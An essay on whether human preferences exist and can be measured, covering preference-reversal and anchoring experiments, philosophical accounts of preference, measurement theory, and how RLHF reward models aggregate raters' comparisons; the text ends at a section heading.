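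A person might still have a settled preference for the safe bet and be bad at pricing long shots. In the first experiment, selling prices were on average 7 cents below the average winnings for safe bets, but $3.56 above them for long shots. When students in the second experiment stated the most they would pay for a bet, they no longer overpriced long shots and reversed less often. This suggests that selling prices are a poor measure of preference, though choices may be a poor one too. The experiments refute the assumption that choices and selling prices measure the same thing, but they don't show whether either measures a preference people already had.

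The results threatened economics, which uses prices and choices interchangeably as evidence of preference. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They offered real money and tried to rule out other explanations, including that people behave oddly because they expect psychologists to deceive them, but the reversals persisted. Cox and Grether later made them less common, according to Collins and James (2015), who explain reversals by a combination of the way people have to respond and randomness in their choices.

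### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

A number that has nothing to do with a product can also affect what people will pay for it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what was the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might commit them to a real purchase.

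The 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than a lower-rated one. They seemed to know which product in each pair was better, but not how much either was worth to them.

In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second tone over headphones. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and asked the others about 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. They all knew what the tone was like, and the gap remained after nine rounds of pricing. But both groups wanted more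 money for longer tones, and in similar proportions.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A woman might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary bottle of wine, and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone offers her the ordinary wine for $25, she could say either yes or no. Once she has said yes, she will also say yes to the rare wine at $25, because it is better. They call this "coherent arbitrariness", because her first answer was arbitrary but her later answers are consistent with it.

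If a question can produce the preference it is meant to measure, passing a test of consistency is weaker evidence of an existing preference than it seems. A person who remembers her earlier choices and tries to be consistent could satisfy the axioms of revealed preference without having had a preference before the first choice. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment shared money consistently, but they may have decided how generous to be in the first problem and then kept to that decision.

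Another experiment tested whether the first number has a special influence. The experimenters played 44 people three different noises. They asked one group about payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, one for each noise, and asked the other group about the same payments in reverse. By the third noise, both groups had considered the same three numbers. The group that had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, although it had just considered 10, while the group that had started at 10 cents asked for 45.

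The effect may be on the prices people name rather than on how annoying they find the noise. In a further experiment, 90 people turned the first three digits of their social security numbers into dollars and cents. Those with higher numbers demanded $5.76 on average, and those with lower numbers $3.55. They then ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and their social security numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. Perhaps people knew how annoying the noise was but had trouble expressing it in dollars, although a sample of 90 could easily miss a small effect.

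Later experiments often found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and reported very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In 2020, economists asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price. The price did not affect how much people then said the wine was worth to them. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), Yoon, Fong and Dimoka contrast the inconsistent results for preferences with the robust results of classic anchoring experiments, in which a number affects people's estimates of a fact.

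*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results, finds a large effect across all kinds of judgement. On average, people who saw a high number gave answers about 0.8 standard deviations above those of people who saw a low one, so a random person from the first group would give a higher answer than a random person from the second roughly 72% of the time. But the review finds evidence that the effect shrinks or disappears when the number is random or people have money at stake. The keyboard experiment met both conditions and had only 11 people in each fifth of the sample, so its more than threefold difference in price is probably far from typical.

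### Learning what one likes

In 1996, Charles Plott, who had earlier tried with David Grether to discredit preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to choose carefully before their choices reflect those preferences. A new customer at a café may order impulsively, but after 20 visits she knows which cake she likes. If Plott is right, the answers people give when an experimenter asks them only once reflect their inexperience.

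Some evidence from auctions supports him. In one experiment, people's opening prices produced the usual reversals, but their final prices produced reversals that involved much less money. But bidders may learn from each other rather than learn their own preferences. Ariely and colleagues point out that people in Cox and Grether's auctions adjusted their bids to the market price.

Ariely and colleagues also ran an auction in which 53 students, in groups of six to eight, competed to be paid for listening to noises. In each round, the three lowest bidders heard the noise and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents, and others a payment of $1. Over nine rounds, bids within each group tended to converge, but the difference between the two sets of groups persisted. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in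 the $1 groups.

An observer who saw only one group might have thought that its members were discovering what silence was worth to them. But the results would support Plott's view only if people who started with different numbers ended up with similar ones. Nine rounds may be too few for that to happen, and people get far more practice at buying coffee. They choose a house or a cancer treatment only a few times in their lives, however, so even if Plott is right about coffee, they may never discover their preferences about some of the things that matter most.

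### Questionnaires and gambles

Researchers can also ask people the same questions months or years later. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues published a study of 1,507 people who completed 39 measures of risk-taking. These included questions about willingness to take risks, questions about habits such as smoking, and games and gambles. Six months later, 109 of the people completed all the measures again. A general score, based mostly on what people said about themselves, correlated at about 0.85 with the same score the first time. Results from the games and gambles were much less stable, and correlated only weakly with the questionnaire answers and with each other.

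*Meta-Analyses of the Temporal Stability and Convergent Validity of Risk Preference Measures*, by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, reports the same pattern across many data sets and questions whether the different measures capture the same thing. Something similar may be true of preferences about other people. Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter followed villagers in Paraguay for several years and reported in 2015 that survey answers about social preferences were more stable than behaviour in experiments.

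Noise explains part of the disagreement. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its results that reflects lasting differences between people. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a gamble 0.4, and the traits they measure have a correlation of 0.5, the results will on average have a correlation of only

0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.28.

A single gamble is likely to give a noisy measurement, because a moment's inattention or a mistake in arithmetic can change the answer. Gambles also distinguish poorly between people if most people respond to them similarly. Averaging over many gambles reduces the noise, but it doesn't help if different gambles measure different things.

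Questionnaires about risk and choices between gambles also differ in content. A mountaineer may insure everything she owns. To answer a questionnaire about her general willingness to take risks, she has to weigh her climbing against her insurance. A $10 gamble involves neither, and her choice may depend mainly on how she calculates the odds.

Stable answers to questionnaires may also be partly misleading. Someone who thinks of herself as cautious may give the same answer every year because she remembers how she described herself, regardless of how she behaves. One check is whether people's answers predict their behaviour. In the Global Preference Survey, published in 2018, Armin Falk and colleagues asked roughly 80,000 people in 76 countries about risk, patience, trust, altruism and reciprocity. They had chosen the questions that best predicted what German students did in experiments with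 real money. In the survey, people who said they were patient were more likely to save, and those who said they were willing to take risks were more likely to be self-employed. Answers made up at random would not predict such things, though a link across thousands of people may be too weak to reveal much about any one of them.

### Uses for a constructed answer

A preference that people construct on the spot can still follow a rule. If a shop learns that a sign saying "was £80" makes customers willing to pay £10 more for a coat, it can predict its sales without knowing whether anyone had a price in mind before seeing the sign. People may also compare things consistently even when a starting number changes the prices they give. In the first noise experiment, people asked for about 2.3 times as much to hear a minute of noise as to hear ten seconds, whichever number they had started from.

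Suppose a city council is considering a barrier that would prevent a million such noises and cost $300,000. If silence is worth 8 cents per noise, as in some of the auctions, the barrier is worth $80,000 to residents. If it is worth 59 cents, the barrier is worth $590,000. The council's decision would depend on a number that someone mentioned before the auction. But if two barriers cost the same and one prevents more noise, the council can choose between them without putting a price on silence.

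Constructed preferences are also a problem for people who use choices to judge wellbeing. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later article by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, argues that if people do not reliably know what they like, we cannot assume that voluntary trade makes them better off. A man who sells one bet for 400 points and buys another for 550 has agreed to both trades, but perhaps only because he had to name a price each time.

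One remedy is to show people their inconsistencies and let them reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the interviewer explained that their answers, like the stamp collector's preferences, left them open to a money pump. The other two refused to change. The revised answers may be closer to what the students wanted, but the interviewer pressed harder on those who held out, so some may have given in to please him.

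One student explained that the long shot had looked different when he was not comparing it with another bet. Someone deciding which of the two bets to give him should therefore ask him to choose between them. His selling prices would be more useful to a buyer.

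## Preferences as facts or as tools of explanation

The student who chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot gave the experimenter two rankings. Asking which ranking was his real preference assumes that he had one apart from his choice and his prices. Whether he did depends partly on what kind of thing a preference is. Lambert and colleagues report the view that preferences are a methodological tool rather than a fact about what people value. If that view is right, there may be no fact about his preference for a measurement to get right or wrong.

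### Five accounts of preference

*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. Economists would explain this by saying that he prefers to drink coffee and believes Starbucks has coffee and his office doesn't. There are at least five accounts of what it means to say that he prefers to drink coffee.

Behaviourists hold that a preference is a pattern of choice, so "Franz prefers coffee to tea" means that he would choose coffee over tea in certain circumstances. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates this claim from two others that share the name "revealed preference theory". One is a research programme that began as an attempt to remove utility from economics and now supplies methods for constructing utility functions from a limited set of choices and predicting other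 choices. The other is the rule that economists should use only choices as evidence. An economist can accept both and still think that choices are evidence of something else. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists, similarly, dig up pots to develop theories about the people who used them.

Behaviourism in economics is also only a claim about "preference" as a technical term. Beck notes that a behaviourist can tell a waiter she prefers red wine and mean what anyone else would mean.

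Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that cause choices. Dietrich and List draw on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the job it does. If some state of Franz combines with his beliefs to move him towards coffee, it counts as a preference, whatever it is made of. Their argument has three premises:

1. The best economic theories contain relations or functions that do the job of preferences and beliefs, and the theories could not be true without them.
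2. In a normal science, we should provisionally treat whatever the best theories are committed to as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

We should therefore provisionally treat preferences as real. Dietrich and List compare them to the Higgs boson, a particle whose existence was part of physical theory long before anyone detected it.

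People with Allais's pattern of choices do not maximise expected utility, so there is reason to doubt at least one economic theory. But most of the theories that economists have proposed instead also contain a ranking of options, so this casts more doubt on how people's preferences are structured than on whether they exist. The second premise is easier to resist. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks scientists can accept a theory because it is right about everything observable, without believing in the unobservable things it mentions. Someone who holds this view about electrons will hold it about preferences too.

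Daniel Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) gives a more specific account, in which a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one thing above another, subjective because it belongs to the person, and total because it takes into account everything that matters to her in the choice. Franz may crave coffee, but he has a preference only once he has weighed the craving against the price, the walk and what his doctor told him. Such a preference is much like a judgement, so we can ask Franz for his reasons and criticise them.

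In "What Preferences Really Are" (2018), Erik Angner denies that economists use the word this way or that they should. He argues that preferences in economics do not need the kind of explicit definition Hausman was looking for, and that Hausman has instead described one useful way of interpreting the theory. Similarly, the axioms of geometry state how points and lines are related, and a geometer can prove theorems from them without saying what a point is. If Angner is right, preferences may be one kind of thing in a shopper and another in a company.

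Guala reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He holds that preferences are dispositions, which are tendencies to do something in certain circumstances. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, and we can know this without knowing any chemistry. Preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. For example, whether Tony goes to his favourite pizzeria depends on whether he thinks it is open. Preferences can also have many causes. Guala imagines that Tony was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, his stomach turned at the thought of it. The second time, he remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit. Each refusal came from a different process, but each time it was true that he preferred not to eat pepperoni pizza.

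Naming a disposition does not explain how it works. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, but this leaves out what opium does to the body. Guala therefore separates the work of economists, who use preferences to explain choices, from that of psychologists, who explain why people have those preferences. He thinks prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, does some of each. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and mind losing £10 more than they enjoy gaining £10. The theory uses these preferences to explain choices, and offers a psychological account of their shape, based on how people simplify options before evaluating them.

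Instrumentalists treat preferences as devices for predicting and explaining behaviour, without claiming that they exist. The best-known argument for this approach comes from Milton Friedman's essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953). Friedman gives the example of an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles and collisions and could calculate instantly. This assumption predicts his shots very well, even though nobody thinks he does the calculations. Friedman concluded that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. If people buy things as if they were maximising a utility function, an economist can use the function without checking whether anything in their minds corresponds to it.

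Dietrich and List treat instrumentalism about preferences as part of behaviourism, but a person can hold one view without the other. A behaviourist thinks that "Franz prefers coffee" is true or false depending on what Franz would choose, while an instrumentalist only needs the statement to be useful.

### A committee, a crab and a habit

Economists and biologists apply the theory of choice to many things besides a person thinking about what to buy. Guala describes a three-member university committee that has to rank three job candidates.

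| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

University rules require a three-member hiring committee to compare two candidates at a time by majority vote. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith. The committee's preferences form a cycle, although each member's ranking is consistent. The order of the votes then decides who gets the job. If the committee compares Smith and Jones first, Smith wins that vote but loses the next to Brown, who gets the job. If it starts with Jones and Brown, Smith gets the job, and if it starts with Brown and Smith, Jones does.

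One person can produce the same pattern. Suppose a man choosing between three cars simplifies the decision by comparing two at a time and picking the one that is better on more of the features he cares about. Car X is the most comfortable, followed by Y and then Z. The order is Z, X, Y for speed and Y, Z, X for price. He will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A friend might help him by asking how much speed is worth to him compared with comfort. That would not help the committee, because nobody on it is confused. To break its cycle, the university would have to change the voting rules or a member would have to change her mind.

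Guala's animal examples include hermit crabs, which live in shells that other creatures have left behind. Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells and found them more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. In another study, laboratory mice had to work for different kinds of water, and they worked for less of it as the effort required rose, much as shoppers buy less when prices rise. Guala concludes that crabs and mice have genuine preferences, because their behaviour changes systematically with costs and benefits.

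The five accounts give different answers about whether there is a preference in these cases and in Tony's third refusal.

| Account | The committee | The crab | Tony's habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Yes, a cyclic one | Yes | Yes |
| Functionalist mentalism | Only if groups can have mental states | Yes, if a state of the crab does the right job | Yes |
| Total comparative evaluation | No, only its members have one | Probably not | Only if he still holds an earlier judgement |
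| Dispositional view | Yes, because of the voting rules | Yes | Yes, if the habit responds to costs |
| Instrumentalism | It may help to assume one | It may help to assume one | It may help to assume one |

Hausman's account fits the fewest cases. He could reply that he is describing people, and that biologists use the word "preference" in a wider sense. His account also fits most habits, because people do not have to repeat a judgement every time they act on it. If someone asked Tony why he never orders pepperoni, he could give a reason and stand by it. The account does not fit a man who reaches for a light switch where it used to be, because he does not think that wall is better and would be annoyed to find his hand there.

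The light switch is harder for the behaviourist, because reaching for the old wall is a pattern in the man's behaviour. Guala's account suggests that the theory of choice covers a habit only if people drop it when it becomes a disadvantage, and that some other theory has to explain the rest. His example is a cocaine habit that stays the same whatever the drug costs, though he adds that even addicts rarely ignore the price completely.

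Functionalists can say that the committee and the crab have minds in a thin sense, because something in each functions as a preference. Guala objects that this would matter to scientists only if a single science of the mental could explain people, committees, crabs and robots together, and he doubts that there will be one. He accepts that the dispute is partly about words. Both sides can still agree that the committee's preference exists and that the voting rules produce it.

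### The attempt to revive revealed preference

Philosophers have mostly rejected behaviourism for two reasons, which Beck calls the argument from belief and the argument from causality. The first is the circularity in the example of the two diners, where the observer can't infer preferences from choices without already knowing beliefs. Beck adds that many economic models have separate functions for a person's beliefs and her preferences. If her preferences were simply her choices, the preference function alone would be enough to predict what she will do, but the models also need her beliefs.

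The second argument is that nothing can cause itself. If Franz's preference for coffee is just the fact that he chooses coffee, it can't explain why he chose it. Kate Vredenburgh replied in 2020 that an explanation can work without giving a cause, by showing that an event fits a pattern that covers many others. A person understands Franz's purchase this morning better after learning that he buys coffee every morning, pays more for it when he has to, and switches to tea only above £5. But a café owner can't use this pattern to predict whether Franz would still come if his office installed a coffee machine, unless the pattern already includes offices with machines.

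Johanna Thoma defended behaviourism in two 2021 papers. She argues that economists mostly have data on choices, so if preferences are choices, economists don't need a further inference that might go wrong. Beck replies that a safer inference is of little use if its result cannot explain or predict what we want it to. Thoma also thinks that behaviourism keeps economics separate from psychology, protects it from doubts about particular psychological processes, and lets it apply to agents who decide in very different ways. Beck replies that functionalism has all three advantages, since it too ignores what a preference is made of.

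Thoma's other argument is about how detailed preferences have to be. A woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste. On Tuesday she has an important meeting and drinks tea to stay calm. To give her a consistent ranking, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea before a meeting". Her everyday desires, such as wanting to be calm, are much less specific. Thoma concludes that the preferences economists attribute to people don't play the same role as desires in everyday explanations, so functionalists cannot treat the two as the same. She argues that Hausman's account does no better, because there is little evidence that people usually form such detailed judgements before they act.

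Beck thinks this argument rests on problematic assumptions about how functionalists identify mental states. One possible reply is that economists need not take the role of a preference from everyday speech. They could decide that role within their own theory, as physicists do for electrons.

The example also seems to fit Guala's view better than Thoma's. On Monday, the woman already had a tendency to drink tea before meetings, just as a glass is fragile even while it sits in a padded box. Her two simple desires explain this tendency, and she never had to think about the combination, so her detailed preference is not a judgement she has made. Nor is it merely a pattern in her choices, since it existed before she made the second choice.

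### The source for the claim that preferences do not exist

None of these accounts has to deny that people have preferences. Even an instrumentalist only declines to say that they do. Lambert and colleagues cite Hadfield and Weingast for the claim that preferences do not exist, but that article is about how a society comes to have the rule of law and does not make the claim.

In the first half of their paper, Hadfield and Weingast review earlier theories of law and argue that most of them assume what they should explain. Some assume a government strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the rules. Others assume that people already have a taste for fairness or for obeying the law. Hadfield and Weingast describe experiments in which people prefer to divide money fairly, and they do not dispute the results. They object that a theory that starts from such preferences does not explain where those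 preferences came from.

Their own theory depends on preferences throughout. In it, two buyers trade repeatedly with one seller. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as breaking a contract. She can punish the seller only by refusing to trade with him for one period, and this deters him only if both buyers do it at once. The buyers can't communicate, so they need a public institution, such as a court, to classify what the seller does as a breach or not.

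Each buyer will join a boycott only if she expects the other to join and prefers life under the court's rules to life without them. Suppose a boycott costs her £30 in lost trade, but the court's rules will later save her £50 by preventing conduct she objects to. She then has reason to join. If the rules match her views so badly that they will save her only £20, she will stay out, and the seller can do as he likes. Hadfield and Weingast use this reasoning to explain why legal rules tend to be public, clear and stable. In their account, a buyer has to predict how the court will classify conduct and how the other buyer will respond before she gives up any trade.

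This theory gives a reason for caution about inferring preferences from choices. A buyer may boycott a seller whose conduct she thinks is perfectly fair, because the court has called it a breach and she wants people to go on respecting the court. An observer who took her boycott as a sign of what she thought of the seller would be wrong. Like the dinner guest's apple, this example supports a limited version of the content claim, and it makes sense only if the buyer has a preference that the observer misses.

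Lambert and colleagues' description is closer to Friedman's view, or to "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), in which Gul and Pesendorfer argue that an economic theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices. But most behavioural economists want to bring more psychology into economics, and Gul and Pesendorfer were arguing against that. According to Guala, behavioural economists have kept the traditional idea of preference and disputed what people's preferences are like.

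### From "tools" to "unmeasurable"

Even without a good citation, a sceptic could argue that preferences are tools of explanation, that such tools do not exist, and that nobody can measure what does not exist.

The second step is doubtful, because a concept can be a tool and still describe something. Contour lines on a map are a tool for walkers, and they also describe how steep the hill is. Measurement may be possible even where there is no object to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity is in the hole, where there is no material, but an engineer can still locate it, correctly or incorrectly, by hanging the ring from two points in turn and marking where the vertical lines cross.

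The third step depends on what "measure" means. If measuring a preference means assigning numbers that reproduce a ranking, an instrumentalist can do it as well as anyone. The theorems about utility functions require the ranking to meet certain conditions, but they hold whether or not it is a mental state. However, the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2004 that a test measures something only if that thing exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. An instrumentalist who accepts this definition cannot claim to measure preferences, but he loses little else, because he can still produce the same numbers and make the same predictions with them.

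### Measuring temperature without a theory of heat

People measured temperature long before they agreed what it was. In the eighteenth century, some thought heat was a weightless fluid and others thought it was the motion of small particles. Making a thermometer required neither theory. An instrument maker marked the level of the liquid in melting ice and in boiling water and divided the distance between the marks into 100 equal parts.

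Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how thermometers containing different liquids disagreed. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, one with alcohol read about 44 and one with water about 26. Nobody could check them against the real temperature, because the only way to find that out was to use a thermometer. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass did not always agree. Air thermometers did, even when he varied the density of the air, so he chose air. He avoided relying on any theory of heat.

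Disagreement about what preferences are does not show that we cannot measure them. But economists would need methods that agree on the order of people's preferences. Mercury and alcohol thermometers give different numbers but rank temperatures in the same order, so a conversion table can reconcile them. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students ranked the safe bet first when they chose and the long shot first when they named a price, so no conversion table can reconcile their choices with their prices.

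Physicists also had to decide which instruments to reject. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C and then expands, so the reading on a water thermometer can fall when the temperature rises. Physicists could reject water thermometers because many other instruments agreed with each other and contradicted them. Selling prices may be a similarly faulty measure of preferences. But at least for risk preferences, the other measures do not agree well enough to show which one to reject.

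### Traits that nobody can see

Psychologists have the same difficulty with abilities and attitudes. They call a characteristic that they infer from answers, and cannot observe directly, a latent trait. In a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability that a pupil answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is her ability and b is the difficulty of the question. A pupil with an ability of 1 will get a question of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time, one of difficulty 1 half the time, and one of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time. This is the formula for Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, with ability and difficulty in place of the two rewards.

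The model implies that if fractions are harder than percentages for one group of pupils, they are harder for every group. If pupils at one school do better on fractions and pupils at another do better on percentages, the model fails. No single number for each pupil will explain the answers, and the test does not measure one ability. A good fit supports the idea of a single ability but doesn't prove it, because several abilities that always develop together would give the same results.

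Psychologists examine a test's construct validity to find out whether it measures what it is supposed to. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced this idea in 1955 for traits that have no agreed standard to compare a test with. Researchers state how the trait should be related to other things, then check whether the test results are related to them in that way. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that different methods of measuring one trait should agree, and should agree more closely than measures of different traits that use the same method.

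Measures of willingness to take risks do poorly on the first requirement, since questionnaires and gambles agree only weakly. The questionnaires do better at predicting behaviour such as self-employment. A researcher can therefore have good evidence that a questionnaire measures something stable and useful without knowing whether the same thing determines which gambles people choose. She could test this by giving people gambles with simpler arithmetic. If their choices then moved closer to their questionnaire answers, the original gambles were probably measuring skill at arithmetic as well as willingness to take risks.

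A number can be useful without measuring a trait. Sociologists, for example, often combine income, education and occupation into an index of social status. A pay rise increases a woman's score, but no earlier increase in a hidden quantity of status caused the pay rise. The index summarizes her income, education and occupation, and researchers can choose the weights to suit their purpose. An instrumentalist can think of a utility function in the same way, as a summary of someone's choices that helps predict further choices.

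### What an index of choice can do

An index like this can make precise predictions that turn out to be wrong. A canteen manager might record which dish a regular customer chooses whenever only two are available. She picks soup over pie 73% of the time, and pie over curry 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, soup scores 1 more than pie, and pie scores 1 more than curry. Soup therefore scores 2 more than curry, so the manager should expect her to choose soup over curry about 88% of the time. If she chooses it only 60% of the time, the index has failed and he needs a better one. He can build, test and replace the index without any opinion about her mind.

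Suppose the index predicts every choice she makes, and she chooses soup because she wrongly believes the pies contain nuts. A mentalist will say the index is wrong about her, because she likes pie better. An instrumentalist can't say this, but he can make a similar claim, that the index will stop predicting her choices if someone shows her the ingredients. Many disputes about what a person really prefers turn into disputes about what she would do in other circumstances, and an instrumentalist can take part in those.

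Dietrich and List think this understates the difference. They discuss a version of Sen's polite guest, who takes the largest apple at home but never at a dinner party. She may be following a rule of politeness, or she may want the other guests to approve of her, and either would explain her choices. A realist has a reason to find out which is true, for instance by asking her, or by leaving three apples in an empty kitchen for guests who have yet to arrive. Dietrich and List quote the economist Peter Wakker, who accepts Friedman's argument when the aim is to predict a limited range of behaviour fixed in advance. Wakker says we usually also want concepts that will work in situations nobody has foreseen, and such concepts need to match the processes that lead to the choice.

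Sometimes no further choice would help decide between two accounts of a person's preferences. A student who revises every evening may want to pass, or she may want to fail but plan badly, and nothing she does or says will show which. A realist can insist that at most one of these accounts is true. An instrumentalist considers them equally good and can prefer the first only because it is easier to use. Few people would mind giving up the question of which is true in the student's case. But a doctor who asks whether a patient refuses treatment because she accepts death or because she misunderstands the odds wants to know which explanation is true, not which is easier to use, even if she would refuse in every circumstance he could arrange.

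The larger loss is of evidence about wellbeing. Hausman and Michael McPherson argued in 2009 that satisfying a preference is not the same as benefiting someone, but that preferences are often good evidence of what benefits people. This holds when people are thinking of their own good, know the relevant facts and judge them well. The customer's choice of soup is then evidence that soup is good for her, because she has considered the question and knows more about it than the manager does. If the index only summarises what she picks, and she picks whatever is nearest the till, a high score for soup gives no reason to think that more soup would benefit her.

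Believing that preferences are real does not fill this gap by itself. On Guala's view the committee has a real preference for Smith over Jones, but appointing Smith does not make the committee better off, and the crab's attachment to its shell may or may not be good for the crab. The evidence has to show that the preference comes from something like a judgement about one's own good, which is the part of Hausman's account that the other four leave out. An instrumentalist could try instead to check whether people report being happier when they get what the index ranks highest. But then his evidence of what benefits them would be their reports of happiness, and he would be using the index only to predict what they are likely to choose.

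## Models trained on human judgements

Chatbot developers pay people to compare answers, fit a statistical model to the comparisons, and train the chatbot to give answers that score well on it. The fitted model, known as a reward model, is a much larger counterpart of the canteen manager's index of a customer's choices. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it led Lambert and colleagues to ask whether preferences can be measured at all.

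### Fitting a reward model

A rater sees a question and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and produces a score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks A. It is the Boltzmann rationality formula with β fixed at 1 and scores in place of rewards, so if A scores 1 higher than B, the probability is again 73%.

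Developers fit the model by adjusting the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the total penalty is smallest when the difference is 1. The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change it.

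The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from how it answered before. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Human comparisons are now one source of training data among several. A computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right, and developers also use AI systems instead of people to compare answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that human comparisons may matter less as these methods spread, but think such comparisons remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. No automatic check will show whether a letter of condolence is tactful. An AI judge can rate the letter, but someone then has to check whether its ratings are any good. *Aligning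 to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which AI judges relied on superficial cues.

### What the four doubts predict

Models trained on human judgements predict new comparisons better than chance. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) fitted a model to people's judgements of which answers were more helpful. It agreed with the raters on 72.6% of new comparisons, so something other than chance was guiding their choices. If raters had no preference between most answers, as the existence claim implies, they would have chosen more or less at random, and the model would have done little better than a coin toss.

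Raters' choices may reflect something other than helpfulness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that longer answers look more helpful and that raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. If so, a model trained on those choices would agree with raters very well while steering the chatbot towards long, confident answers. More comparisons from the same raters would not expose the problem, because they would have the same fault.

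If the stability claim is right, a model should do well on comparisons collected in the same way as its training data, and worse when the wording or the date changes. Even if raters' preferences were stable during collection, they might change later. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the data as a static snapshot that does not update as users and the world change.

A model can predict comparisons perfectly without identifying what individual raters want or how much they want it. The reason is partly mathematical.

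### One score for many people

Suppose half the raters choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. If the data do not record who made each choice, they show only that A won half its comparisons. The fitted difference is then zero, as it would be if every rater were indifferent. Fitting the two groups separately would give differences of about 2.2 and −2.2. Training a chatbot on the single score would not push it towards either answer, although nearly everyone has a clear preference.

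Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, her mood, or the instructions she received. They prove that when hidden context is present, a model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often each one beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score.

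The Borda count can produce strange rankings. Suppose three answers have the following utilities for two groups of raters, on a scale comparable between people, and each rater always picks the answer she likes better.

| Raters | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in five | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Two in five | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 6.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

A has the highest average, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But 40% of raters prefer B to A and all of them prefer B to C, so B's average win rate is 70%, while A's is 60%. The best-fitting scores match these average win rates rather than the result for each pair, so they put B about 0.3 ahead of A. They therefore predict that 58% of raters will prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A.

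If the developers had never shown anyone answer C, A would have come first. The dinner guest also ranked two options differently when a third was available, but she had a reason to, whereas here nobody's opinion of A or B depends on C.

Raters, like voters, can manipulate a Borda count. If the larger group pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Few raters know enough about the other raters to plan this. But *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, cites studies in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a learning system. They sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. This resembles preference falsification, except that the rater wants to influence a machine rather than please her neighbours.

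### How much people care

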